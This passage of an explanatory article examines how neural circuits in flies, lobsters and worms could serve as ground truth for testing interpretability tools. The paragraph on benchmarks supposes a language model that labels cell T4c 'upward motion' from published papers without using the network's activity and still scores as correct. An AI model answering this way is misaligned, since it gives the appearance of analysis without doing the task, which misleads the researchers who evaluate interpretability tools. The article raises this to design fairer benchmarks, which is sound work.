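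These results came from simulations with a lot of random noise in each neuron, and recovery was best at the highest of the three noise levels. Noise can help because it changes each neuron's activity independently, which makes it easier to tell which neurons affect which others. For the same reason, Fiete Lab recommends disturbing a circuit before recording from it.

Allier and colleagues recovered the model's parameters, but that is far from explaining how the model detects motion. They also had two advantages that would be hard to reproduce in a fly: they recorded every neuron in the simulation, and their tool assumes that a neuron responds to a weighted sum of signals from its inputs, which is exactly how flyvis works. T4 cells in the fly don't work this way, because one input changes the cell's response to another.

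### Truth about the model and truth about the fly

Cells in the flyvis model share names with cells in the fly, so claims about the two are easy to confuse. "T4c detects upward motion", for example, may be true of only one of them. Anyone can easily check the claim about the model by running it and measuring the cell's response, but checking the claim about the fly requires recordings from animals.

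Dhawan measured how often the simulated cells' preferred directions differed from the fly's. The 50 models have eight T4 and T5 subtypes each, which makes 400 cases. The preferred directions were within 45 degrees of the fly's in 190 cases. Random directions would give about 100, so the wiring and the task do make the models more likely to reach the fly's solution, but more than half of the cases don't match it. A second measure, which used moving edges, also gave 190 matches in total, including 51 of the 80 cases from the ten best models.

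Some differences between flyvis and the fly follow from the model's equations, so training can't remove them. In the fly, T4 responds more strongly to excitation when light silences Mi9, but in flyvis a cell only adds its inputs. If excitation contributes 20 units, it contributes 20 whatever Mi9 is doing. A tool that reported that Mi9 only subtracts from T4's voltage would be right about flyvis but would miss the mechanism that seems to matter most in the fly.

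The simulated cells only add up their inputs, and this limitation weakens some of the model's apparent successes. Lappalainen and colleagues report that simulated T4 and T5 cells show null-direction suppression without preferred-direction enhancement, in agreement with the voltage recordings of Gruntman and colleagues. But the simulated cells cannot amplify their inputs on their own, so this agreement is weak evidence about which mechanism the fly uses. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that adjust whole circuits.

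| Question | Answer in flyvis | Answer in the fly |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response to motion depend on T4 and T5? | Heavily in 40 of 50 models, less in the rest | Yes |
| Which direction does T4c prefer? | Upward, downward or neither, depending on the model | Upward |
| What does Mi9 do to T4? | Subtracts from its voltage | Also changes how strongly it responds to excitation |
| Does a stationary sawtooth pattern of brightness look as if it is moving? | Hardly at all | Yes, flies turn in response |

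The last row covers an illusion that depends on T4 and T5 in real flies. Dhawan expected at least 35 of the 50 models to reproduce it. Three models reproduced it for each of the two versions of the pattern, and none did for both. Some of the models reproduce reverse-phi, but this is poor evidence of a fly-like mechanism because ordinary image-processing networks without fly wiring reproduced it too.

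Interpretability tools are tested fairly when their answers are scored against the model they examine. If a tool examines a version of flyvis in which T4c prefers downward motion and labels the cell "downward motion", a benchmark based on the fly literature would mark the label wrong, although it describes the network correctly. Marking a wrong label correct is the more worrying error. A language model that writes the labels and is given the name "T4c" could answer "upward motion" from published papers without using the network's activity, and the same benchmark would accept the answer. A benchmark built on flyvis should therefore hide the cell names and measure the correct answers separately in each trained version.

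Even then, the reference answer is incomplete. The wiring and physical mechanism of flyvis are known exactly, and researchers can measure the function of any part, though nobody has written down the algorithm of each trained version. Researchers can use Dhawan's 604 measured effects to test a claim about which connections matter, but they would need further experiments to check a tool's description of the steps of the computation.

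Anyone who wants to use flyvis to learn about the animal still needs recordings from flies, but a small number may help a lot. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in flies, the remaining models also had the correct ON or OFF preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

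## The fly's heading circuit

T4 and T5 cells come in four subtypes each, so a short list of preferred directions describes them reasonably well. Another circuit in the fly brain tracks which way the animal is facing. This heading is a single continuous angle, so a list of separate features is the wrong kind of description for it. Biologists have good evidence about how the circuit stores the angle, which makes it a useful test of whether a feature-discovery tool can identify one continuous variable.

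### How a ring of neurons can store an angle

The leading explanation is a ring attractor. In this model, neurons are arranged in a circle, and each represents one heading. Neighbours excite each other, and every active neuron inhibits the whole ring. These connections keep one group of neighbouring neurons active. The position of this group, called the bump, stores the heading.

A ring of eight neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose each active neuron sends 2 units of excitation to itself and to each of its two neighbours, and 1 unit of inhibition to every neuron. A neuron is active at the next step if it receives more excitation than inhibition. In the table, neurons 3, 4 and 5 are active at the start.

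| Neuron | Active now | Excitation | Inhibition | Active next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | Yes | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 6 | No | 2 | 3 | No |

The bump stays where it is, and it would be equally stable anywhere else on the ring. If five neighbours are active instead, the two at the ends switch off, leaving three.

The ring needs a second set of neurons to follow a turn. Suppose that while the animal turns, these send 2 extra units of excitation from each active neuron to the next one clockwise. If neurons 3, 4 and 5 are active at first, neurons 3, 4, 5 and 6 are active after one step, and 4, 5 and 6 after two. The bump keeps moving until the turn ends. This ring can store only a few headings, but real neurons vary in how active they are, so a real bump can sit between two of them.

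Theorists proposed ring attractors in the 1990s to explain cells in rodents that fire when the animal faces a particular direction. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has been able to measure how those cells are connected in mammals, which made the idea hard to test.

### Tests in living flies

In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration* (2015), Seelig and Jayaraman described activity in fruit flies that looked very much like a ring attractor's. They held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a floating ball, surrounded by a screen whose picture rotated as the fly turned. As it walked, they imaged calcium in what biologists now call EPG neurons, whose input branches fill a doughnut-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body. They divided the doughnut into 16 wedges and saw a single bump of activity,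 about 82 degrees wide at half its height, which moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

One bright stripe, two identical stripes and a scene with many features each produced a single bump of about the same width, so the bump was not simply an image of what was on the screen. In darkness the bump still followed the fly's turns, though errors built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the circuit retained the last heading, sometimes for more than 30 seconds.

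The direction each wedge corresponded to differed from fly to fly and occasionally changed between trials. A tool that correctly labelled one wedge "facing the stripe" in one recording might therefore be wrong to use that label in the next.

Seelig and Jayaraman called their results only "suggestive of" ring attractors, since the EPG neurons might have been copying a heading stored elsewhere. In *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), Kim, Rouault and colleagues tested this by changing the activity directly. They gave EPG neurons a light-sensitive channel and aimed a laser at one part of the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. After they switched the laser off, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. If the neurons had only been copying a heading, the old bump should have returned.

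The fly's bump drifted through neighbouring positions, which is evidence against a simpler circuit in which the most active neurons just silence the rest. Such a circuit could also maintain a single bump, but the bump should sometimes vanish and reappear far away. Kim and colleagues also measured the laser power needed to make the bump jump to a new place. Jumps of 90 and 180 degrees needed about the same power, which fits a network with narrow excitation and uniform inhibition better than one whose connections change gradually around the whole ring. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

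PEN neurons move the bump when the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues, 2017) found that PEN neurons on the right side of the brain become more active during right turns, and those on the left during left turns. The two groups excite EPG neurons slightly further around the ring in opposite directions, so the direction of the turn determines which way the bump moves. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that stimulating PEN neurons moves the bump predictably, and that flies need these neurons to track their heading in the dark.

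When Turner-Evans and colleagues blocked the output of PEN neurons, the results only partly matched their model. The bump became weaker, as predicted. The model also predicted that the bump would move less, but instead it often drifted.

The ring also needs inhibition, which probably comes at least partly from Delta7 (Δ7) neurons. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares models in which Δ7 neurons provide the inhibition with models in which it comes from ring neurons, inhibitory cells that also carry visual signals into the circuit. The connection from EPG to PEN neurons is uncertain too, and *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* suggests that it may run through Δ7 neurons.

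| Cell type | Role | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| EPG | Excitatory; its bump of activity stores the heading | Can it sustain a bump without PEN? |
| PEN | Excitatory; moves the bump during turns | How directly does EPG excite it? |
| Δ7 | Inhibitory; helps to keep the bump single and stable | How much inhibition comes from ring neurons instead? |

### One angle or sixteen features

Suppose a researcher gives recordings from this circuit to a sparse autoencoder. If activity across the wedges has the shape of a cosine wave, the whole population's activity traces a circle as the fly turns. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* describes recordings from insects as having roughly this shape. (The bump that Seelig and Jayaraman imaged was narrower than a cosine wave, so its loop would also bend into other dimensions.)

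If an autoencoder can use only one of 16 evenly spaced directions at a time to represent headings on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring directions are 22.5 degrees apart and no heading is more than 11.25 degrees from the nearest one. The autoencoder can choose any length along that direction, so the smallest possible error is the sine of the angle between the heading and the direction. The worst error is therefore sin(180°/16), or about 0.195. The table gives the results for other numbers of directions.

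| Directions, one active at a time | Worst error | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.707 | 81.8% |
| 8 | 0.383 | 95.0% |
| 16 | 0.195 | 98.7% |
| 32 | 0.098 | 99.7% |

With 16 directions, the autoencoder would reconstruct nearly all of the variation but yield 16 "heading features" for a single variable. With 32 directions, it would reconstruct the variation even more accurately but yield twice as many features.

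If two units could be active at once, four directions (up, down, left and right) would be enough to rebuild every point exactly. But the usual sparsity penalty discourages this solution. To rebuild a point halfway between up and right, both units need a value of 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41, while a single unit pointing at it needs a value of 1. An autoencoder with spare units can therefore reduce its loss by giving each small range of headings its own unit.

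Each of the 16 labels would be an accurate tuning curve, much like those neuroscientists draw for single EPG neurons. But the list would omit the facts that make the circuit a compass: the features form a closed loop, neighbours on the loop stand for similar headings, and the fly has only one heading at a time. A benchmark should give full marks only to a tool that reports one circular variable.

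Heading is still a single variable in a ring with few neurons, even if the ring has separate resting states. In the simulations in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, the bump settled into one of a limited set of positions after the input stopped, but the same circuits could represent headings in between while the input lasted. The resting positions therefore limit how accurately the circuit remembers a heading.

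### Sparse autoencoders on curved features

Experiments on artificial data confirm that autoencoders can split up a circle in this way. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a plain circle. (A feature manifold is a feature that occupies a curve or surface instead of a single direction.) Autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 units all divided the circle into arcs, with different units active on different arcs. Adding units kept reducing the loss slightly, and it could take dozens of units before the loss levelled off.

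Using more units to divide a common curve more finely could also prevent an autoencoder from finding other features, because it leaves fewer units for rare ones. Michaud and colleagues calculated the best way to allocate 100 million units when the most common feature was a curve of this kind and all the others were simple. When extra units on the curve kept reducing the loss slowly, the autoencoder found only 3 million features.

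They don't know whether this happens in real models. When they let the points vary in their distance from the centre as well as in direction, the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape, and a few units were enough to represent it. The fly's circuit may be closer to this case, since Turner-Evans and colleagues found that the bump grows stronger when the fly turns faster. A benchmark that used only perfect circles might therefore exaggerate the problem.

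Language models also seem to have curved features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that activity in Meta's Llama 3.1 forms curved shapes for concepts such as days of the week, colours and temperature. When they moved the activity along a curve, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly.

They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent such a shape:

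- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of units rebuilds the whole shape, like the four directions with two active at once.
- **Shattering:** different units cover different parts, like the 16 directions.
- **Dilution:** many units overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

In artificial data built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, capture was best when the limit on how many units could be active at once was about four. In Llama, each of five autoencoder designs mostly produced dilution. Many of their units had tuning curves like a neuron's. When the input was a year, some units responded to a particular final digit and others to the decade.

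It may still be possible to recover the shape by working out which units belong together. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of active and inactive units the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where sᵢ is 1 if unit i is active and −1 if it is not. The number hᵢ accounts for how often the unit is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between units i and j. Units that work together have a positive link. Units that cover different parts of a curve exclude each other, so they have a negative one. A strong link of either sign is a reason to put two units in the same group.

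Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping units, using three units each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one unit is active when another is, separated the three concepts most clearly. Neither the similarity of the units' directions nor ordinary correlation separated them. The four-direction example shows why similarity can fail, because "up" and "right" are at right angles, as two unrelated features might be. The test was very small, with nine units, and Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping after training as an unreliable workaround.

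Researchers can also look for the ring directly. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, used the fly's wiring to build artificial networks and trained them to remember a heading. They first found the two directions along which EPG activity varied most. Then they applied persistent homology, which draws growing discs around the data points and records how long any hole between them stays open. One long-lasting hole indicates a loop. Of 36 trained networks, 31 passed this test and returned to the ring quickly after a disturbance. Silencing the Δ7 neurons made all 31 less accurate.

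However, the test missed irregular loops. Networks with heavily shuffled wiring stored headings on a distorted loop and remembered them to within about 1 to 5 degrees, but the test found no ring in any of them. A researcher relying on the test would have overlooked how those networks stored the heading.

The order of the neurons around the ring was easier to recover. Yad and Nabila placed EPG neurons with similar connections close together on a flat map and read each neuron's angle from its position. In the two flies with independent anatomical labels, the angles agreed with the labels at 0.99 or better, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.24 to 0.55 for shuffled labels. But the wiring does not show which direction in the world each position represents, because that can change between trials.

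### Nine wiring maps of one circuit

The connectome seems to be a particularly good reference answer here because the wiring has a clear pattern. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* reports that the main cell types connect consistently all around the ring. But a connectome is a measurement, and each step in making it can change the map. Software traces the neurons and detects synapses in microscope images, people correct some of the mistakes, and a filter usually removes the weakest connections.

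Yad and Nabila measured how much the heading circuit varies between flies and with how the data are processed. They compared nine versions of the circuit, one from each of four flies and five made by reprocessing the data from one of those flies in a different way. For each type of connection, they calculated how its strength was spread over eight ranges of angle around the ring. The distance between two versions is roughly the share of connection strength that falls at different angles, so a distance of 0.09 means about 9%.

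| What changed | Same fly? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of connections | Yes | 0.022 and 0.038 |
| Proofreading | Yes | 0.000 and 0.104 |
| Synapse detector | Yes | 0.084 and 0.090 |
| The fly, and usually the laboratory's methods too | No | 0.108 to 0.212 |

Changing only the synapse detector on the same fly produced a difference in measured wiring 78 to 83% as large as the smallest difference between flies. On three other measures of distance, the figure ranged from 56 to 115%. This comparison covers only one fly, and one of the two detectors is several years older than the other, so two modern detectors might agree more closely. Even so, a researcher who finds a difference between two flies' connectomes can't assume that the flies' brains differ.

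The trained networks were much more sensitive to changes in their weights than the maps were. They remembered a heading for 40 time steps with an error of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees. When Yad and Nabila strengthened or weakened all the weights by 1% in some of the most accurate networks, the error rose from below 1 degree to between 10 and 28 degrees.

Such a small change matters because a ring attractor has to be finely balanced. If the balance is slightly wrong, the bump drifts towards a few preferred positions. If the bump starts 20 degrees from the nearest of these and each time step multiplies that distance by 0.998, the distance after 40 steps is 20 × 0.998⁴⁰, or 18.5 degrees, an error of 1.5 degrees. With a factor of 0.98, the distance shrinks to 8.9 degrees and the error is 11.1 degrees.

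None of the networks worked when Yad and Nabila moved their trained parameters to another fly's wiring. The median errors were 82 to 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees that random guessing would give. Some networks failed even on another version of the same fly's wiring, although the distance between the two versions was only 0.022. The researchers then trained new networks with random noise, which made them less accurate but more robust. They also let about 30 parameters, one for each cell type, adjust to the new wiring.

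| Difference between the wirings | Median error before adjustment | Median error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, same fly | 45° | 8° |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° |

These failures are better evidence about the training method than about flies. A network that fails when its weights change by 1% will fail on almost any other map, however accurate. Real flies manage with an imperfect compass. In recordings from 15 flies, the bump drifted gradually away from the true heading in darkness, and much less when the fly could see a bright landmark. Yad and Nabila also cite an earlier analysis that fitted the four connectomes separately and found that adjusting a few cell types turned each into a ring attractor. All four maps are therefore compatible with the same mechanism, although they differ in the details.

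This limits how a benchmark can use a connectome as ground truth. The general plan of the circuit is a safe reference answer, because it appears in every version and experiments on living flies support it. A list of individual connections is much less reliable. In one fly, the filter removed about 19% of the connections that another version of the map kept. In another fly, depending on the filter, 26 to 34% of the connections among the main cell types appeared with only one of the two synapse detectors. So if a tool reports a connection that is missing from the map, the map may be wrong.

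A benchmark should specify the exact connectome version and score each tool against at least two reconstructions of the same animal. If a tool's answer differs from one reconstruction by no more than the two reconstructions differ from each other, that difference is not grounds for marking the answer wrong.

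## The crab's stomach rhythm and the worm's wiring diagram

Some nervous systems are so small that biologists can name each neuron and find the same one in other animals of the species. Biologists have studied two of these systems for decades: a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach in crabs and lobsters, and the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. If a nearly complete list of parts and connections were enough to explain a circuit, it should be enough to explain these two.

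### A rhythm built from inhibition

The stomach cluster, called the stomatogastric ganglion, produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. A pacemaker group of one AB neuron and two PD neurons, joined by electrical connections, fires first, followed by the single LP neuron and then five to eight PY neurons. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) gives measurements from 99 lobsters. A cycle lasted 1.5 seconds on average, with LP starting about 53% of the way through and PY about 76%.

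All the chemical synapses in this core circuit are inhibitory. LP and PY fire because they rebound when inhibition stops:

1. The pacemaker neurons, which burst without any input, silence LP and PY.
2. When their burst ends, LP recovers first. Most of its inhibition comes from AB through a fast synapse, while most of PY's comes from PD through a slow one.
3. LP fires a burst, which also inhibits the PD neurons.
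4. PY recovers and fires, and its inhibition of LP probably helps to end LP's burst.
5. The pacemaker fires again.

This explanation depends on synapse strengths and the neurons' electrical properties as well as on the wiring. Prinz, Bucher and Marder wanted to know how precisely tuned these strengths and properties have to be.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

They simulated a simplified circuit with one neuron for each of the three groups and seven synapses. They measured the strength of a synapse by its conductance, which is how easily it lets current flow, in nanosiemens (nS). Each synapse had one of five strengths between 0 and 100 nS, or one of six if it led to PY. At 100 nS, a synapse almost completely controls the receiving neuron's voltage. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different mixtures of ion channels. Four synapses had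 five settings and three had six, so the number of circuits was

5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000

About 20% of the circuits (4,047,375) fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then checked 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of its average in lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

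The successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of the three neurons, and six of the seven synapses appeared at every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals.

Prinz and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of success. They chose one fast, one medium and one slow circuit, and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, within 10% of each on all 15 features. Most of the synapses in each group still varied in strength over the full range. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce completely different activity if their neurons differed, so a correct list of synapse strengths would not be enough to predict the rhythm.

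Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different mechanisms or parameter settings produce the same behaviour. It differs from redundancy, in which one circuit contains a spare part, because each circuit may need all of its parts even though another circuit does the same job with different settings.

How much real lobsters vary is less certain. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same conductance in the same named neuron differed severalfold between animals. This is much less than the model's range, where the strongest synapses are over 30 times as strong as the weakest nonzero ones. They also point out that real circuits have to keep working when the animal's own chemicals adjust them, which could rule out many of the successful models. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of models can settle how real circuits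 are built.

The result does not seem to depend on one kind of model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a search for pyloric rhythms in much simpler simulated neurons. The circuits it found all fired in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

### What happens when the settings change

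*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tests how well such circuits tolerate changes. The researchers used a search algorithm to find 100 versions of a similar three-neuron model, all with normal rhythms but with widely different parameters. Each version had 34 adjustable conductances. Seven were synapses, and the other 27 were intrinsic, which means that they belonged to the neurons themselves, nine to each. The researchers then changed either all the synapses or all the intrinsic conductances at random:

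new conductance = old conductance × (1 + δu)

Here u is a random number between −1 and 1, drawn separately for each conductance, and δ sets the size of the changes. When δ is 1, a conductance can be anywhere between zero and twice its original value. The researchers tried 1,000 sets of changes for each value of δ and counted how often the rhythm persisted.

In all 100 models, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses more often than changes of the same relative size to the intrinsic conductances. The comparison is a little uneven because there were seven synaptic changes and 27 intrinsic ones. If each change had an independent 3% chance of destroying the rhythm, the rhythm would survive seven changes 81% of the time and 27 changes only 44% of the time. But when the researchers varied just two conductances at a time in two models, the synapses could again vary more without destroying the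 rhythm, so the number of changes probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The model may also be less sensitive to synaptic strength because all its synapses are inhibitory. Strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less and less effect as the receiving neuron's voltage approaches its lower limit. The researchers accept that circuits dominated by excitation might be more sensitive.

Some changes cancelled out. One neuron stopped spiking when its sodium conductance fell and one of its potassium conductances rose. Another kept spiking even though its sodium conductance also fell, because its potassium conductance fell further. Spiking depended on the balance between the two conductances. An interpretability tool that scored only connections would not detect this balance, or the other intrinsic conductances to which these circuits are most sensitive.

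### Why there is no single answer to match

Suppose a tool takes a recording of the pyloric rhythm and estimates the strength of every synapse. Hundreds of very different sets of strengths could fit the recording about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the tool has found the one set that the recorded animal actually has. To check the answer, a researcher would need to measure the synapses in that same animal, because another lobster's strengths could differ.

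Averaging conductances over many lobsters could give values that don't produce the rhythm. If a rhythm needed two conductances with a product close to 4, one lobster could have 1 and 4, and another could have 4 and 1. The averages, 2.5 and 2.5, have a product of 6.25, so they would not produce the rhythm.

A claim that one connection is important has the same problem. Suppose LP starts firing 0.2 seconds after the pacemaker's burst ends. PY's delay is its own recovery time plus extra time from the slow synapse. The table gives the times in seconds for two imaginary circuits.

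| Circuit | PY's own recovery time | Time added by the slow synapse | PY starts | PY starts without the slow synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The two circuits produce the same rhythm when intact. Without the slow synapse, PY still fires after LP in circuit 1 but fires before LP in circuit 2. An ablation tool would correctly identify the synapse as dispensable in circuit 1 and essential in circuit 2, so the synapse's importance for the pyloric rhythm depends on the circuit.

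The trained models of fly vision differed in a similar way, and in both cases the remedy is to measure the correct answer separately in each simulated circuit. A benchmark could also include claims that hold in nearly every working version, such as that the synapse from LP to PY is weak and that PY tends to receive strong slow inhibition. The strong slow inhibition appeared both in the successful models and in experiments on real animals.

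### A reflex traced by killing cells

White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) used an electron microscope to produce a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, published in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. Some of the same researchers had already worked out the circuit that makes the worm back away when touched gently near the head and move forward when touched gently near the tail.

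Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced this reflex through six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (which pass signals between other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. That makes 85 cells, more than a quarter of the worm's neurons. To find out what the cells do, the researchers killed the precursors of particular cells with a laser and watched how the animals behaved. The table gives the roles of the six receptors, taken from a later review, *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*.

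| Receptor | Responds to gentle touch on | Role in the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Two ALM cells and AVM | Front of the body | Trigger backward movement |
| Two PLM cells | Rear of the body | Trigger forward movement |
| PVM | Rear of the body | Neither necessary nor sufficient |

PVM would be a useful test for an interpretability tool. A tool that labels neurons by what activates them would correctly label it "gentle touch at the rear". But the ablations don't support inferring from this label that PVM makes the worm escape. PVM might still contribute a little when the other cells are present, or have a role in some other behaviour.

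This is a strong reference answer because the wiring helped researchers choose which cells to kill and the behaviour was easy to score. One weakness is that the animals grew up without those cells, so the rest of the nervous system may have had time to adjust.

### Signals that the wiring did not predict

Tracing every behaviour by killing cells would take a very long time, so a simulation of the wiring diagram would be useful if it could predict how signals travel. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, collected the measurements needed to test whether it can. They engineered worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein and a calcium indicator. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron with a short pulse of light and recorded how the others responded.

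Experiments on 113 worms gave results for 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The real share is probably higher, because the strict statistical test left many pairs undecided.

A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so synapse counts alone would be an unfair prediction. Randi and colleagues instead simulated the whole connectome, so that signals could take every available path. They estimated from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits. They then compared the predicted and measured responses using

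R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, even after the researchers rescaled its predictions to fit as well as possible. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the simulation was very poor at predicting the size of the response in a given pair.

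The simulation may have had the wrong strengths and signs. For example, the worm neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY through other chemicals. So Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their own measurements, without adding new connections. Agreement improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons can release small molecules called neuropeptides, which spread through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release them. In the mutants, a smaller share of neuron pairs were functionally connected, and the responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring.

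The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to RID. All three responded strongly in normal worms, and the responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. These three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes.

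A wider search found 53 neuron pairs with a reliable response in normal worms and a reliable lack of one in the mutants. These are candidates for communication entirely outside synapses. There are probably more, because the search would miss any pair that communicates both through synapses and outside them.

Neuropeptides don't explain most of the mismatch, though, since the wiring predicted the mutants' responses poorly too. The simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons may be wrong. The researchers also held the worms still during the recordings, and even when free to move, worms of this strain crawled at about 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Responses also varied between trials, and some changed from excitation to inhibition.

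But the disagreement does not depend entirely on the simulation. In many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse, one neuron reliably failed to respond to the other. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) describe the same limit in the fly in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*. They propose combining experiments with statistics to measure how strongly neurons affect each other, and call the resulting map an effectome.

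Researchers have also started to map the signals that neurons send through neuropeptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on which neurons make each neuropeptide, which neurons have each receptor, and which peptides activate which receptors. The network is dense, and several of its most connected neurons are cells that biologists have hardly studied. Like the ordinary connectome, it shows only the routes that signals could take.

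The worm's wiring predicts some properties of its neural activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites recordings in which well-connected hub neurons were strongly associated with activity across the brain, and inhibiting several hubs disrupted that activity. The paper, however, describes the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

For an attribution tool, the measurements by Randi and colleagues are a better reference answer than the connectome because they record what one neuron does to another. They also predicted the correlations in the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. But they include indirect effects, so a tool that reports only direct connections could be right and still disagree with them. Because the researchers stimulated only one neuron at a time, the measurements also cannot test claims about how two inputs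 interact.

### How few recordings can be enough

The same connectome is compatible with many patterns of activity, as the trained fly models showed. For example, it does not show whether an input of 4 gives a neuron an activity of 2 or 8.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons a researcher would have to record to choose between these patterns. They simulated a "teacher" network in place of the brain and gave a second network, the "student", the teacher's connections but not its single-neuron parameters, such as each neuron's sensitivity. They then trained the student to match recordings from some of the teacher's neurons and checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

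The student could predict the other neurons well above chance from a small number of recorded ones. The minimum number depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns are needed to describe it), not on the size of the network. Without the connectome, the student could not predict the unrecorded neurons.

A simplified example shows why size need not matter. Suppose 1,000 neurons all receive mixtures of two shared signals, p and q, and the connectome gives the mixture for each neuron. One neuron receives p + q and another receives p − q. If a researcher finds that these inputs are 5 and 1, then p is 3 and q is 2. A third neuron that receives 2p + q must have an input of 8, and the researcher can calculate the inputs to the other 997 from the same two measurements. With three shared signals, the researcher would need to measure three suitable neurons. The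 student's task is harder because recordings show each neuron's activity instead of its input, and the student has to learn how the neurons respond.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also tested networks based on two real connectomes, a movement circuit in fly larvae and the heading circuit in adult flies. They use their theory to estimate which neurons would be most useful to record next. Recordings from a few well-chosen neurons might rule out most of the wrong models, which could make incomplete recordings much more valuable for testing interpretability tools.

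The method may work less well on a real animal, because the student had exactly the teacher's connections. A student built from the worm's synapses could not directly represent a neuropeptide that travels from RID to URX.

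## Discovery methods run on real neural data

Most of the tests so far used simulated networks, where researchers can measure the right answer. Others have run discovery methods on neural recordings, on networks fitted to recordings, or on real wiring diagrams, and compared the results with what biologists already knew. The comparison is more convincing if it is blind, meaning whoever judges the match doesn't know the expected answer. It also needs a negative control, in which researchers run the same analysis on something that lacks the structure they are looking for, as in the dead salmon study.

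### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

Sparse autoencoders descend from a method that Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996). They wanted to explain why many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process images, respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They cut small patches from photographs of natural scenes and looked for patterns φ that could rebuild each patch I from only a few patterns at a time, by minimising

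‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the patch, and S is a penalty that grows with that amount. The two terms correspond to the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the two methods share a mathematical template, with one applied to images and the other to a network's activity.

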